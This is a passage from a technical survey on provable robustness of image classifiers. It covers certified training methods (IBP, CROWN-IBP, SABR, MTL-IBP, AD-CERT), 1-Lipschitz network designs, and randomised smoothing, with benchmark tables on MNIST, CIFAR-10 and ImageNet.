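On these networks, the new method took 4 to 25 seconds per image without splitting, compared with 7 to 8 for the original. It imposed the tilted ellipsoid only on the first layer, so extending it to deeper layers may improve the results. The gains on the nine retrained networks were smaller, from 2 to 11.5 percentage points without splitting. With splitting, the new method reached 70.5% on ConvLarge, two percentage points below the ceiling.

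The rerun also casts doubt on the semidefinite solver's 53% on the MLP. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues give a ceiling of 50.5% for this network and radius, compared with 54% in the earlier paper. Their results for α-CROWN, SDP-CROWN and the Lipschitz product match the earlier ones exactly, which suggests that both papers used the same weights and images. If so, the solver's 53% includes at least five images with known counterexamples.

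## Training networks whose L-infinity balls can be proven

Many networks withstand strong attacks at radii where verifiers can prove almost nothing. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) trained an MNIST network adversarially, on PGD attacks at ε = 0.1. The network classified 98.97% of the test images correctly under strong attacks, but a branch-and-bound verifier couldn't prove robustness for any of the first ten, even with 1,000 seconds for each. Certified training closes most of this gap by using a verifier's bounds during training.

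### Why robust networks can be hard to verify

Some of the gap may consist of counterexamples that attacks miss. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 for which PGD, with 200 steps and ten restarts, found no counterexample at ε = 0.1. An exhaustive search then found one, which the network classifies as a 2.

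The other reason is that adversarial training doesn't tighten a verifier's bounds. Suppose we let the weight of x2 in the running example vary between 0 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + w·x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − w·x2).

With w = 1 this is the original network. For all of these w, h1 + h2 never exceeds 2ε on the L-infinity ball, so the robust radius is 0.6. Interval analysis bounds the sum by 2(1 + w)·ε, so it certifies only 0.6/(1 + w). At ε = 0.5, an attack ends at a point such as (0.5, 0), where the sum is 1.0 regardless of w. Training on that point therefore does not change w, but training on the interval bound moves w towards zero.

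Certified training also leaves fewer neurons unstable, which makes verification easier. Mao and colleagues sampled 50 points in each ball and counted the neurons that were on at some points and off at others. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, interval training left about a third as many of these neurons as EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training.

### Interval training

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the margins m_1, m_2, … over the rival classes:

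ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m_1) + e^(−m_2) + …).

The loss falls as the margins grow. If we replace each margin with a lower bound that holds on the whole ball, the result is therefore an upper bound on the loss at every point in the ball. Interval training, usually called IBP for "interval bound propagation", gets these lower bounds from interval analysis. Gowal and colleagues minimise

L = κ·ℓ(margins at the centre) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(interval lower bounds on the margins).

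Training starts with κ = 1 and ε = 0, which is ordinary training, then slowly lowers κ to ½ and raises ε to its final value. Gowal and colleagues found the gradual increase in ε necessary, and they often got better results by training at a larger radius than the one they tested. For example, their best network for MNIST at radius 0.1 came from training at 0.2. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the warm-up by using starting weights that keep the intervals from growing at each layer and a penalty that controls which neurons are on.

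This is how the losses at ε = 0.5 depend on w in the running example:

| w | Radius certified by intervals | Robust radius | Attack loss | Interval loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

At w = 0 the interval bound is exact, but the network's output no longer depends on x2. The original network assigns the point (0, 1.5) to class B, and the new one assigns it to class A. If the training data contain class B examples there, obtaining the proof this way lowers clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered inputs.

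Interval training is fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for Wong and Kolter's linear bounds. After training, intervals alone proved 91.8% of the MNIST test images robust at ε = 0.3, and a mixed-integer solver proved 92.0%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, intervals proved 44.1% and the solver proved 50.0%.

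### Why looser bounds can train better

Linear bounds are usually tighter than intervals, but they mostly don't train better networks. Mao and colleagues cite earlier studies that attribute this to the loss becoming less smooth, discontinuous and overly sensitive to the weights. CROWN's rule for the lower slope can cause such a discontinuity. For an unstable neuron with l = −1, the rule sets the slope to 0 if u is just below 1 and to 1 if u is just above. A tiny change in the weights can therefore drop the lower bound on the neuron's output from 0 to −1, whereas interval bounds never jump like this.

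Interval bounds also more strongly penalise the weights that make bounds loose than linear bounds do. In the running example, the linear bound on h1 + h2 is (2 + w)·ε, which falls half as fast as the interval bound when w is lowered.

CROWN-IBP trains with the faster variant of CROWN but uses interval bounds for the hidden neurons. The original version shifts to pure interval bounds during the warm-up. A later version bounds the loss directly instead of each margin, which makes it practical for datasets with many classes. In Mao and colleagues' tests, CROWN-IBP beat interval training, which uses looser bounds, on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, but lost to it by almost three percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

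### SABR and MTL-IBP

The attack loss is a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball, and the interval loss is an upper bound. Newer methods train on a loss between the two.

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies intervals to a small box inside the ball:

1. Run a PGD attack to find a point with a high loss.
2. Place a box of radius λ·ε around that point, with λ between 0 and 1, and shift it if necessary so that it stays inside the ball.
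3. Minimise L_SABR = ℓ(interval lower bounds on the margins over the small box).

In the original running example with ε = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the attack ends at (0.5, 0) and the box is centred at (0.4, 0). On this box, intervals bound h1 + h2 by 1.2, so the margin is at least 0 and the loss is 0.69, between the attack loss of 0.60 and the interval loss of 1.17.

MTL-IBP, from a 2024 paper by De Palma and others, takes a weighted average:

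L_MTL-IBP = (1 − τ)·L_PGD + τ·L_IBP.

With τ = 0.1 the example's loss is 0.66. At small radii both methods often weaken the interval part further. SABR does this by shrinking the ReLU outputs towards zero, and MTL-IBP does it by running its attack on a larger ball.

Neither loss is an upper bound on the worst case. The certificates are still valid because a sound verifier checks the network after training, but the verifier has more work to do. A smaller τ generally raises clean accuracy. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, lowered the corresponding weight in a similar loss on TinyImageNet, and verified accuracy first rose, then fell steeply.

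### Accuracy at the standard radii

Papers in this field often copied competing methods' results, which had been obtained with different verifiers, time limits and amounts of tuning. CTBench, whose final version appeared in 2025, retrains the same seven-layer convolutional network with each method and checks every result with the same verifier, MN-BaB. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then verified accuracy, in percent. TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

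| Training | MNIST 0.1 | MNIST 0.3 | CIFAR-10 2/255 | CIFAR-10 8/255 | TinyImageNet 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.5 / – | 99.5 / – | 91.3 / – | 91.3 / – | 48.0 / – |
| On PGD attacks | 99.5 / ≈0 | 99.4 / ≈0 | 88.7 / ≈0 | 78.7 / ≈0 | 46.8 / ≈0 |
| IBP | 98.9 / 98.3 | 98.5 / 93.8 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.9 / 98.2 | 98.5 / 93.9 | 67.6 / 57.1 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 28.4 / 22.1 |
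| SABR | 99.1 / 98.4 | 98.7 / 93.7 | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.2 / 98.4 | 98.7 / 93.9 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |

The zeros come from only ten images per network. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, checked 500 images on similar adversarially trained networks. Branch and bound proved 1.2% of the images robust on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and none at 8/255, but 17.4% on TinyImageNet.

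Mixing attacks into training helped most at small radii. On CIFAR-10, MTL-IBP gained 11 percentage points of clean accuracy and 8 of verified accuracy over IBP at 2/255, but only 6 points of clean accuracy and almost no verified accuracy at 8/255. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* also finds that recent progress is smaller than earlier papers suggested, especially at large radii. It tunes each method for a range of trade-offs between clean and verified accuracy. SABR generally did best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

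### The best results and their price

Two methods from 2026 add an adversarially trained "teacher" network to the training process. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network so that the values entering its last layer resemble the teacher's. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the new network to give attacked images the class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered images, and adds the interval loss.

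Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT achieves up to 5.4 percentage points more verified accuracy than CC-Dist under identical conditions. The largest gain is on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, where their rerun of CC-Dist reached only 59.8%. De Palma's own CC-Dist network reached 64.6%, within a point of AD-CERT.

The next table compares the highest verified accuracies for ReLU networks with EDAC. Ladner and colleagues report that the certified networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and TinyImageNet are MTL-IBP networks from the 2026 verification competition. The other three are AD-CERT networks. All figures are percentages.

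| Dataset and ε | Ordinary: clean | EDAC: clean | EDAC: correct under attack | Certified: clean | Certified: proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 99.0 | 99.3 | 98.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 95.0 | 98.9 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.3 | 89.2 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 66.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.3 | 79.0 | 42.5 | 53.7 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 48.0 | 46.8 | 33.2 | 41.9 | 28.4 |

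Compared with ordinary training, training for provable robustness lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point on MNIST, 6 points on TinyImageNet, and 8 or 38 points on CIFAR-10, depending on the radius. Small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. When De Palma repeated CC-Dist training six times on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the 95% confidence interval for average verified accuracy was 35.05% ± 0.50, so AD-CERT's lead there may be partly due to chance.

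On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with ε = 1/255, Gowal and colleagues reached 16.0% clean and 6.1% verified accuracy in 2018. CC-Dist now reaches 28.6% clean and 14.1% verified accuracy, while its adversarially trained teacher reaches 40.3% clean accuracy.

### Competing explanations for the lost accuracy

Some of the lost accuracy may come from making the network robust, whether or not that robustness can be proven. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training, which uses no bounds, already loses 12 of the 38 points. Networks trained to be provably robust lose the other 26 as well, and researchers disagree about why.

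One explanation is that interval training constrains the weights too much. Mao and colleagues measure this with propagation tightness. They replace the ReLUs with local linear functions, then divide the width of the best possible bounds by the width of the interval bounds. In the running example with both neurons on, propagation tightness is 1/(1 + w), which rises from ½ to 1 as training removes x2. At small radii, the networks with the lowest tightness had the highest verified accuracy. At large radii the relationship was unclear, so relaxing the constraint alone doesn't help there. Interval error also grows exponentially with depth, so interval training tends to benefit more from wider networks than deeper ones.

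Interval training also switches many neurons off, which may waste capacity. But MTL-IBP switched off more neurons than IBP on MNIST at radius 0.1 and was more accurate. On CIFAR-10, none of the certified methods kept more neurons active at the large radius, so inactive neurons may still matter there.

Poor tuning explains part of the accuracy loss in older results. The competition's MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has 4.7 points more clean accuracy and 1.6 points more verified accuracy than CTBench's, although some of the verified gain may come from the different verifier.

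De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at a radius of 8/255. SortNet, a different architecture whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design, reaches 40.4% verified accuracy at that radius. Its clean accuracy is only 54.8%, about the same as that of the best ReLU networks, so changing the architecture has not recovered the lost clean accuracy. At 2/255, SortNet's verified accuracy is 56.9%, much lower than that of ReLU networks.

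Some images may be inherently hard to certify. Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks on MNIST at an L-infinity radius of 0.3 and found that the verifier couldn't prove robustness for any of the six on 452 of the 10,000 test images. If the networks' failures had been independent, the expected number would have been zero.

### Hard instances for the 2026 competition

Verification becomes difficult again as training relies less on intervals. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with CROWN-IBP and tested at 2/255, Maleki and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN proved 39.5% of 200 images robust, exactly the share that survived PGD attacks. Konstantin Kaulen trained six of the competition's newer networks with MTL-IBP and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, leaving them undecided.

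Nearly half of these timeouts came from a wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255. Its verified accuracy is 60.3%, with another 14.3% of the images undecided. The standard-width network has a verified accuracy of 66.0%, with 6.6% undecided. The wide network could therefore be more robust, but current verifiers can't determine whether it is.

The benchmark contains ten problems from each network. Of each ten, α,β-CROWN had solved two in under 10 seconds, two in 10 to 100 seconds and three in 100 to 1,000 seconds, and had timed out on the other three. The competition allowed six hours for all 60 problems, an average of six minutes each.

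| Tool | Proven | Counterexamples | Solved out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 38 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 11 |

Vibecheck is a new verifier from Stony Brook University that combines several kinds of bounds with branch and bound. SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal baseline that runs a PGD attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It found as many counterexamples as the two leading tools but proved nothing.

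## L2 balls from Lipschitz-bounded networks and from random noise

None of the L2 results so far involve ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Two methods scale to it by avoiding the search for a proof. One builds the network from layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs, so its Lipschitz constant is known before training. The other, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the input and picks the most common class.

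### Dividing the margin by √2

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network, because the constants multiply. Suppose the input to such a network moves by a vector δ.

1. The list of scores changes by some vector Δ that is no longer than δ.
2. The margin of class c over class i changes by Δ_c − Δ_i. The worst case is that one score falls by |Δ|/√2 while the other rises by the same amount, which lowers the margin by √2·|Δ|.
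3. A margin of m therefore stays positive as long as |δ| is less than m/√2.

The certified radius is the margin between the top two logits, divided by √2. Unlike a verifier, this method needs a network built for the purpose and never produces a counterexample.

We can put the running example in this form without changing any of its answers. Let class B's score be s = (h1 + h2)/(2√2) and class A's score be 0.849 − s. Since h1 + h2 has a Lipschitz constant of 2, each score has a constant of 1/√2, and the pair has a constant of 1. The margin at the centre is 0.849, so the certified radius is 0.6, which equals the exact robust radius. The same formula certified only 0.424 for the original form.

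### Layers that cannot stretch distances

Dividing a weight matrix by its spectral norm gives it a constant of 1, but the layer may then shrink most directions, and the margins with them. Orthogonal matrices preserve the length of every vector, so they avoid this problem. An ordinary training step would destroy the orthogonality. Most methods therefore train an unrestricted matrix θ and convert it with a fixed formula. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, collect these formulas, including the following:

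| Method | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | exp(θ − θᵀ) | orthogonal matrix |
| Cayley | (I − θ + θᵀ)(I + θ − θᵀ)⁻¹ | orthogonal matrix |
| BRO | I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | orthogonal matrix |
| AOL | θD^(−1/2) | matrix with norm at most 1 |
| SLL | x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b) | complete layer with constant at most 1 |

Here D is the diagonal matrix whose i-th diagonal entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. For two-by-two matrices, the SOC formula produces exactly the rotations.

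Image classifiers mostly use convolutions, which apply one small set of weights at every position. SOC replaces the powers in the exponential's series with repeated convolutions. Cayley and BRO use a Fourier transform to turn a convolution that wraps around the image's edges into a separate small matrix for each frequency, then make each matrix orthogonal.

SLL stands for "SDP-based Lipschitz layer", and its proof uses the same inequality as LipSDP. Take two inputs that differ by Δx, and let Δz and Δh be the differences before and after the ReLUs. The squared length of the output difference is

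|Δx|² − 4·Δz·D⁻¹Δh + 4·|θD⁻¹Δh|².

The choice of D keeps the last term at or below 4·Δh·D⁻¹Δh. The total is therefore at most |Δx|² minus four times the sum of Δh_i·(Δz_i − Δh_i)/D_i over all neurons. No term of that sum is negative, so the outputs are never further apart than the inputs. With one input, θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|.

LiResNet, from *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), gave the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet. Each of its blocks adds a convolution's output to its input with no activation in between, so the block is a single linear map. Training penalises the product of the blocks' estimated norms instead of forcing every block to be orthogonal.

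The newest design, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), keeps its matrices orthogonal without a conversion formula. It multiplies each matrix by a small rotation at every training step and removes accumulated rounding errors once per pass through the data. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson also proved that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign, so LipNeXt drops convolutions and mixes neighbouring pixels by shifting some channels by one position.

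A ReLU maps all negative values to zero, which erases the distances between them, so many 1-Lipschitz networks instead sort their values in pairs. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of three quarters of its channels. Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

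### Verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

With a Lipschitz constant of 1, a modest margin is enough to certify a useful radius, though a tiny one is not. On one CIFAR-10 image, Brau and colleagues found that an ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of 0.24 around the same image. To enlarge the margins, training typically subtracts an amount such as √2·ρ from the correct class's score, so that this score has to exceed the others by at least that much.

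The next table gives Hu and colleagues' figures for CIFAR-10, in percent. BRONet comes from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing* (2025). The last two networks were also trained on images from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 27 million | 76.3 | 62.6 | 48.7 | 36.0 |
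| AOL | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, generated images | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt, generated images | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

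The extra images made more difference than the architecture. They raised BRONet's verified accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, while LipNeXt, with more than seven times as many parameters, beats BRONet by only 1 to 3 points on the same kind of data. Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt overfitted and did worse than the smaller one at the two larger radii. But more data has diminishing returns, and Brau and colleagues cite a measurement in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to verified accuracy.

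On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a verified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. BRONet reached a verified accuracy of 40.7% with 86 million parameters, but its training data included generated images, unlike LipNeXt's. A second LipNeXt network, trained for a radius of 1, has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a verified accuracy of 22.4% at that radius, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet.

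### Smoothing a classifier with noise

Randomised smoothing starts from any classifier f and turns it into a new one, g. The smoothed classifier g(x) returns the class that f is most likely to return for x + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f returns class A with probability at least p, and p is above ½, then g returns A everywhere within an L2 distance of

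R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, so the radius is about 1.16.

The proof looks for the worst possible f. Suppose the input moves from x to x + δ. The noise now has a different centre, and f may return A less often. The drop is largest if f returns A exactly where the move makes noisy inputs relatively less likely. How much the move changes a point's likelihood depends only on the point's position along the direction of δ. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the near side. Since f returns A with probability p around x, this boundary lies σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from x. Moving a distance |δ| towards it lowers A's probability to

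Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ),

which is above ½ exactly when |δ| is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The proof assumes nothing about f, so it covers networks of any size or architecture. No proof can give a larger radius without more information about f, because the flat-boundary classifier's prediction changes just beyond this one. Brau and colleagues state the same result as a Lipschitz bound, in which the function Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ regardless of the constant of f.

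In the running example we can calculate p exactly. With σ = 0.5, the original network returns class A for 85.3% of the noisy inputs around (0, 0), which gives a certified radius of 0.525. This certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, whose actual robust radius is about 0.55. The original network's robust radius is 0.6, so at (0.58, 0) it still returns A, but the smoothed classifier returns B.

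### Estimating the probability from samples

For a real network, nobody can compute p exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common answer as the candidate class A.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often f returns A.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound on p that is correct with probability at least 99.9%.
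4. If the bound is above ½, return A and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Step 2 needs new copies because reusing the first 100 would favour whichever class got extra votes by chance in step 1. About 99,100 votes out of 100,000 are enough to establish p ≥ 0.99, which gives the radius of 1.16 for σ = 0.5.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all n votes go to A, the bound is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted probability of error. With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the bound is 0.99993, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. With 10,000 samples, the limit is 3.2σ. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 samples, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

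More noise raises the cap but makes the images harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measures this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with one pretrained classifier and 10,000 samples per image. The table gives the percentage of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies at each radius.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
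| 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |

The zeros begin where the cap of 3.2σ makes certification impossible, at 0.8 for the first row and 1.6 for the second.

Sun and colleagues therefore choose the noise level σ separately for each input. They proved that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. A second smoothed network picks σ and certifies a radius within which its choice stays the same. The final radius is the smaller of this radius and the classifier's certified radius. On ImageNet, their system certified 48.0% of images at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. It beat an earlier adaptive method at radius 1, but a fixed σ of 0.5 certified more images at every radius they tested up to 1.5, including 52.4% at radius 1. Their system did better than the fixed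 σ only at radius 2, which the fixed σ cannot certify.

### How the claim differs from a verifier's

A verifier proves a property of the network it receives, whereas smoothing certifies the smoothed classifier g, so the guarantee applies only if g also makes the predictions in use. Predicting with g also requires sampling. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure took 0.15 seconds with 100 samples but abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 samples, it abstained on 1%. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change g's true answer, but may be able to make the vote among the noisy samples close enough that the procedure abstains.

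Each certificate also has a probability of up to 0.1% of being wrong, which Hu and colleagues consider unacceptable for security-critical uses. They argue that lowering it takes far more samples, but the formula for the cap suggests that doubling the samples from 100,000 to 200,000 lowers the permitted error from 0.1% to 0.0001% at the same maximum radius. However, no number of samples reduces the probability to zero.

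The number of network evaluations is a bigger obstacle. Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for all 50,000 validation images at over 1,500 GPU-hours, so researchers usually test a 1% subset. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote and calibrates its radii statistically. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) propagates the noise through a locally linearised network and reports certification almost ten times as fast. However, a linear approximation does not by itself provide the valid lower bound on p that Cohen and colleagues' theorem requires.

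### Why the L-infinity radii shrink

In n dimensions, the corners of an L-infinity ball of radius ε are √n·ε from its centre, so an L2 radius of R certifies an L-infinity radius of only R/√n. For R = 1, this is 0.018 on a CIFAR-10 image and 0.0026, less than one brightness level out of 255, on a 224 × 224 colour image. Converting Gaussian certificates this way is nevertheless the state of the art for smoothing, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

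Increasing σ to compensate soon destroys the image. Certifying ε = 8/255 at 224 × 224 would take an L2 radius of 12.2. At the cap of 3.8σ, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white. Changing the type of noise doesn't solve the problem. In 2020 Blum and colleagues proved that any noise that certifies an L-infinity radius ε for every possible f must have a standard deviation that grows in proportion to ε·√n in almost every coordinate.

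Cohen and colleagues showed that larger versions of an image stay recognisable under more noise, so higher resolution can offset part of the loss. But the ImageNet experiments use the same noise levels as the CIFAR-10 experiments, from 0.25 to 1.

### Denoisers and the newest ImageNet results

An ordinary classifier performs badly on noisy images because its training data contained none, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. In 2022 Carlini and colleagues instead put a pretrained diffusion model in front of a pretrained classifier. They scale the noisy image to match the noise level at one of the diffusion model's steps, remove the noise in a single pass, and classify the result. The certificate remains valid because it holds for any base classifier f, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

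The denoised image can still differ from the original in ways that mislead the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, search for noise that causes especially harmful errors and fine-tune the classifier on the resulting images. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, train one network to replace both the denoiser and the classifier. It first learns similar internal representations for an image at neighbouring noise levels, then learns the class labels.

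The table shows the percentage of ImageNet images certified at each L2 radius. A row can combine classifiers with different values of σ, so a single classifier may not achieve all the figures in it.

| Method | Images tested | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 500 | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues' method, fine-tuned | 100 | 68 | 59 | 39 | 22 |
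| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 100 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |
| Lei and colleagues | 500 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 | – |

At radius 1, these percentages are far above LipNeXt's 22.4%, which is deterministic and takes one run per image. Lei and colleagues' best network took 1 minute 41 seconds per image with 100,000 samples. A smaller one took 6 seconds with 10,000 samples and still certified 45.2% at radius 1. DensePure, which runs several denoising steps and takes a vote on each noisy copy, took 52 minutes per image.

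The ranking of the denoising methods is uncertain. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested 100 images, so their 64% has a 95% margin of error of about nine percentage points, and their lead over the fine-tuned baseline at radius 1 is five images. Results for Carlini and colleagues' original method at that radius range from 41.4% in Lei and colleagues' tests to 54% in Hedayatnia and colleagues' tests, which used a different classifier and different images. That spread is larger than most of the improvements the newer papers report.

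## How large the proven balls are

Verified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at one fixed radius. It doesn't measure how much larger the proven ball around each image could be. A certified radius measures how far an image can change within a method's proof that the prediction stays the same, but it depends on the norm, the network and the image as well as on the verifier.

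### Converting between the two balls

A proof of robustness at L2 radius ρ also proves robustness at L-infinity radius ρ/√n, where n is the number of coordinates. A proof at L-infinity radius ε also proves robustness at L2 radius ε, because no coordinate can change by more than the L2 distance.

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 coordinates, so √n is about 55.4. A proven L2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255. A proven L-infinity radius of 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 8/255, or about 0.031.

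In the running example both robust radii are 0.6, so converting from L-infinity to L2 loses nothing, while converting from L2 to L-infinity gives 0.424. Image classifiers tend to be near the opposite extreme, where the L2 radius is √n times the L-infinity radius. Suppose the margin is linear around an input, with value m at that input and weights w. The L2 distance to the decision boundary is m divided by the length of w, and the L-infinity distance is m divided by the sum of the absolute weights. The L2 distance is therefore larger by a factor between 1 and √n. If the weights look like random draws from a Gaussian, the factor is about 0.8·√n, which is 44 for CIFAR-10.

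Real certificates come close to this figure. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network from the section on linear bounds, the average radius that Weng and colleagues certified was 44 times as large in L2 as in L-infinity. Converting their L-infinity certificate to L2 would lose about 98% of the radius that the same method proves directly, while converting from L2 to L-infinity would lose only 20%.

### Average radii on identical networks

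The most direct comparisons of radii date from 2018. Weng and colleagues ran several methods on the same networks and the same 100 test images, and Zhang and colleagues later reused both to test CROWN. All the networks in the next table were trained in the ordinary way, and each figure is an average radius. The attack column gives the average distance to the counterexamples found by the Carlini–Wagner attack.

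| Network | Ball | Lipschitz product | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Linear programs | Reluplex (exact) | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 | L-infinity | – | 0.031 | – | 0.032 | 0.078 | 0.081 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 | L2 | – | 0.63 | – | 0.92 | – | 1.20 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | L-infinity | – | 0.023 | – | 0.025 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | L2 | – | 0.47 | – | 0.71 | – | 1.23 |
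| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | L-infinity | 0.00007 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.024 | – | 0.148 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | L2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.50 | – | 2.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | L-infinity | below 0.00001 | 0.0009 | 0.0011 | – | – | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers of 2,048 | L2 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.052 | – | – | 0.76 |

For the two small networks, the linear-program column shows results from the version that solves a linear program for every neuron, which was infeasible on the larger networks. On the larger networks, CROWN proved slightly larger balls than a linear-program version that needs less computation, probably because CROWN had tighter limits on the hidden neurons.

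For the L-infinity ball on the MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, Fast-Lin took 1.1 seconds per image, CROWN took 1.4, and the linear programs took 53. For the L2 ball, the linear programs took almost 12 minutes, while the other two took about a second. On the CIFAR-10 network, Fast-Lin took 37 to 60 seconds and CROWN took 49 to 72.

On the two small networks, the exact L-infinity radii are 4% to 16% below the attack distances, so weak bounds cause most of the gap between the certified radii and the attack distances. On the CIFAR-10 network, the attack distance is 16 times CROWN's L-infinity radius. No exact solver could finish on that network, so nobody knows how much of the gap is due to CROWN's weak bounds.

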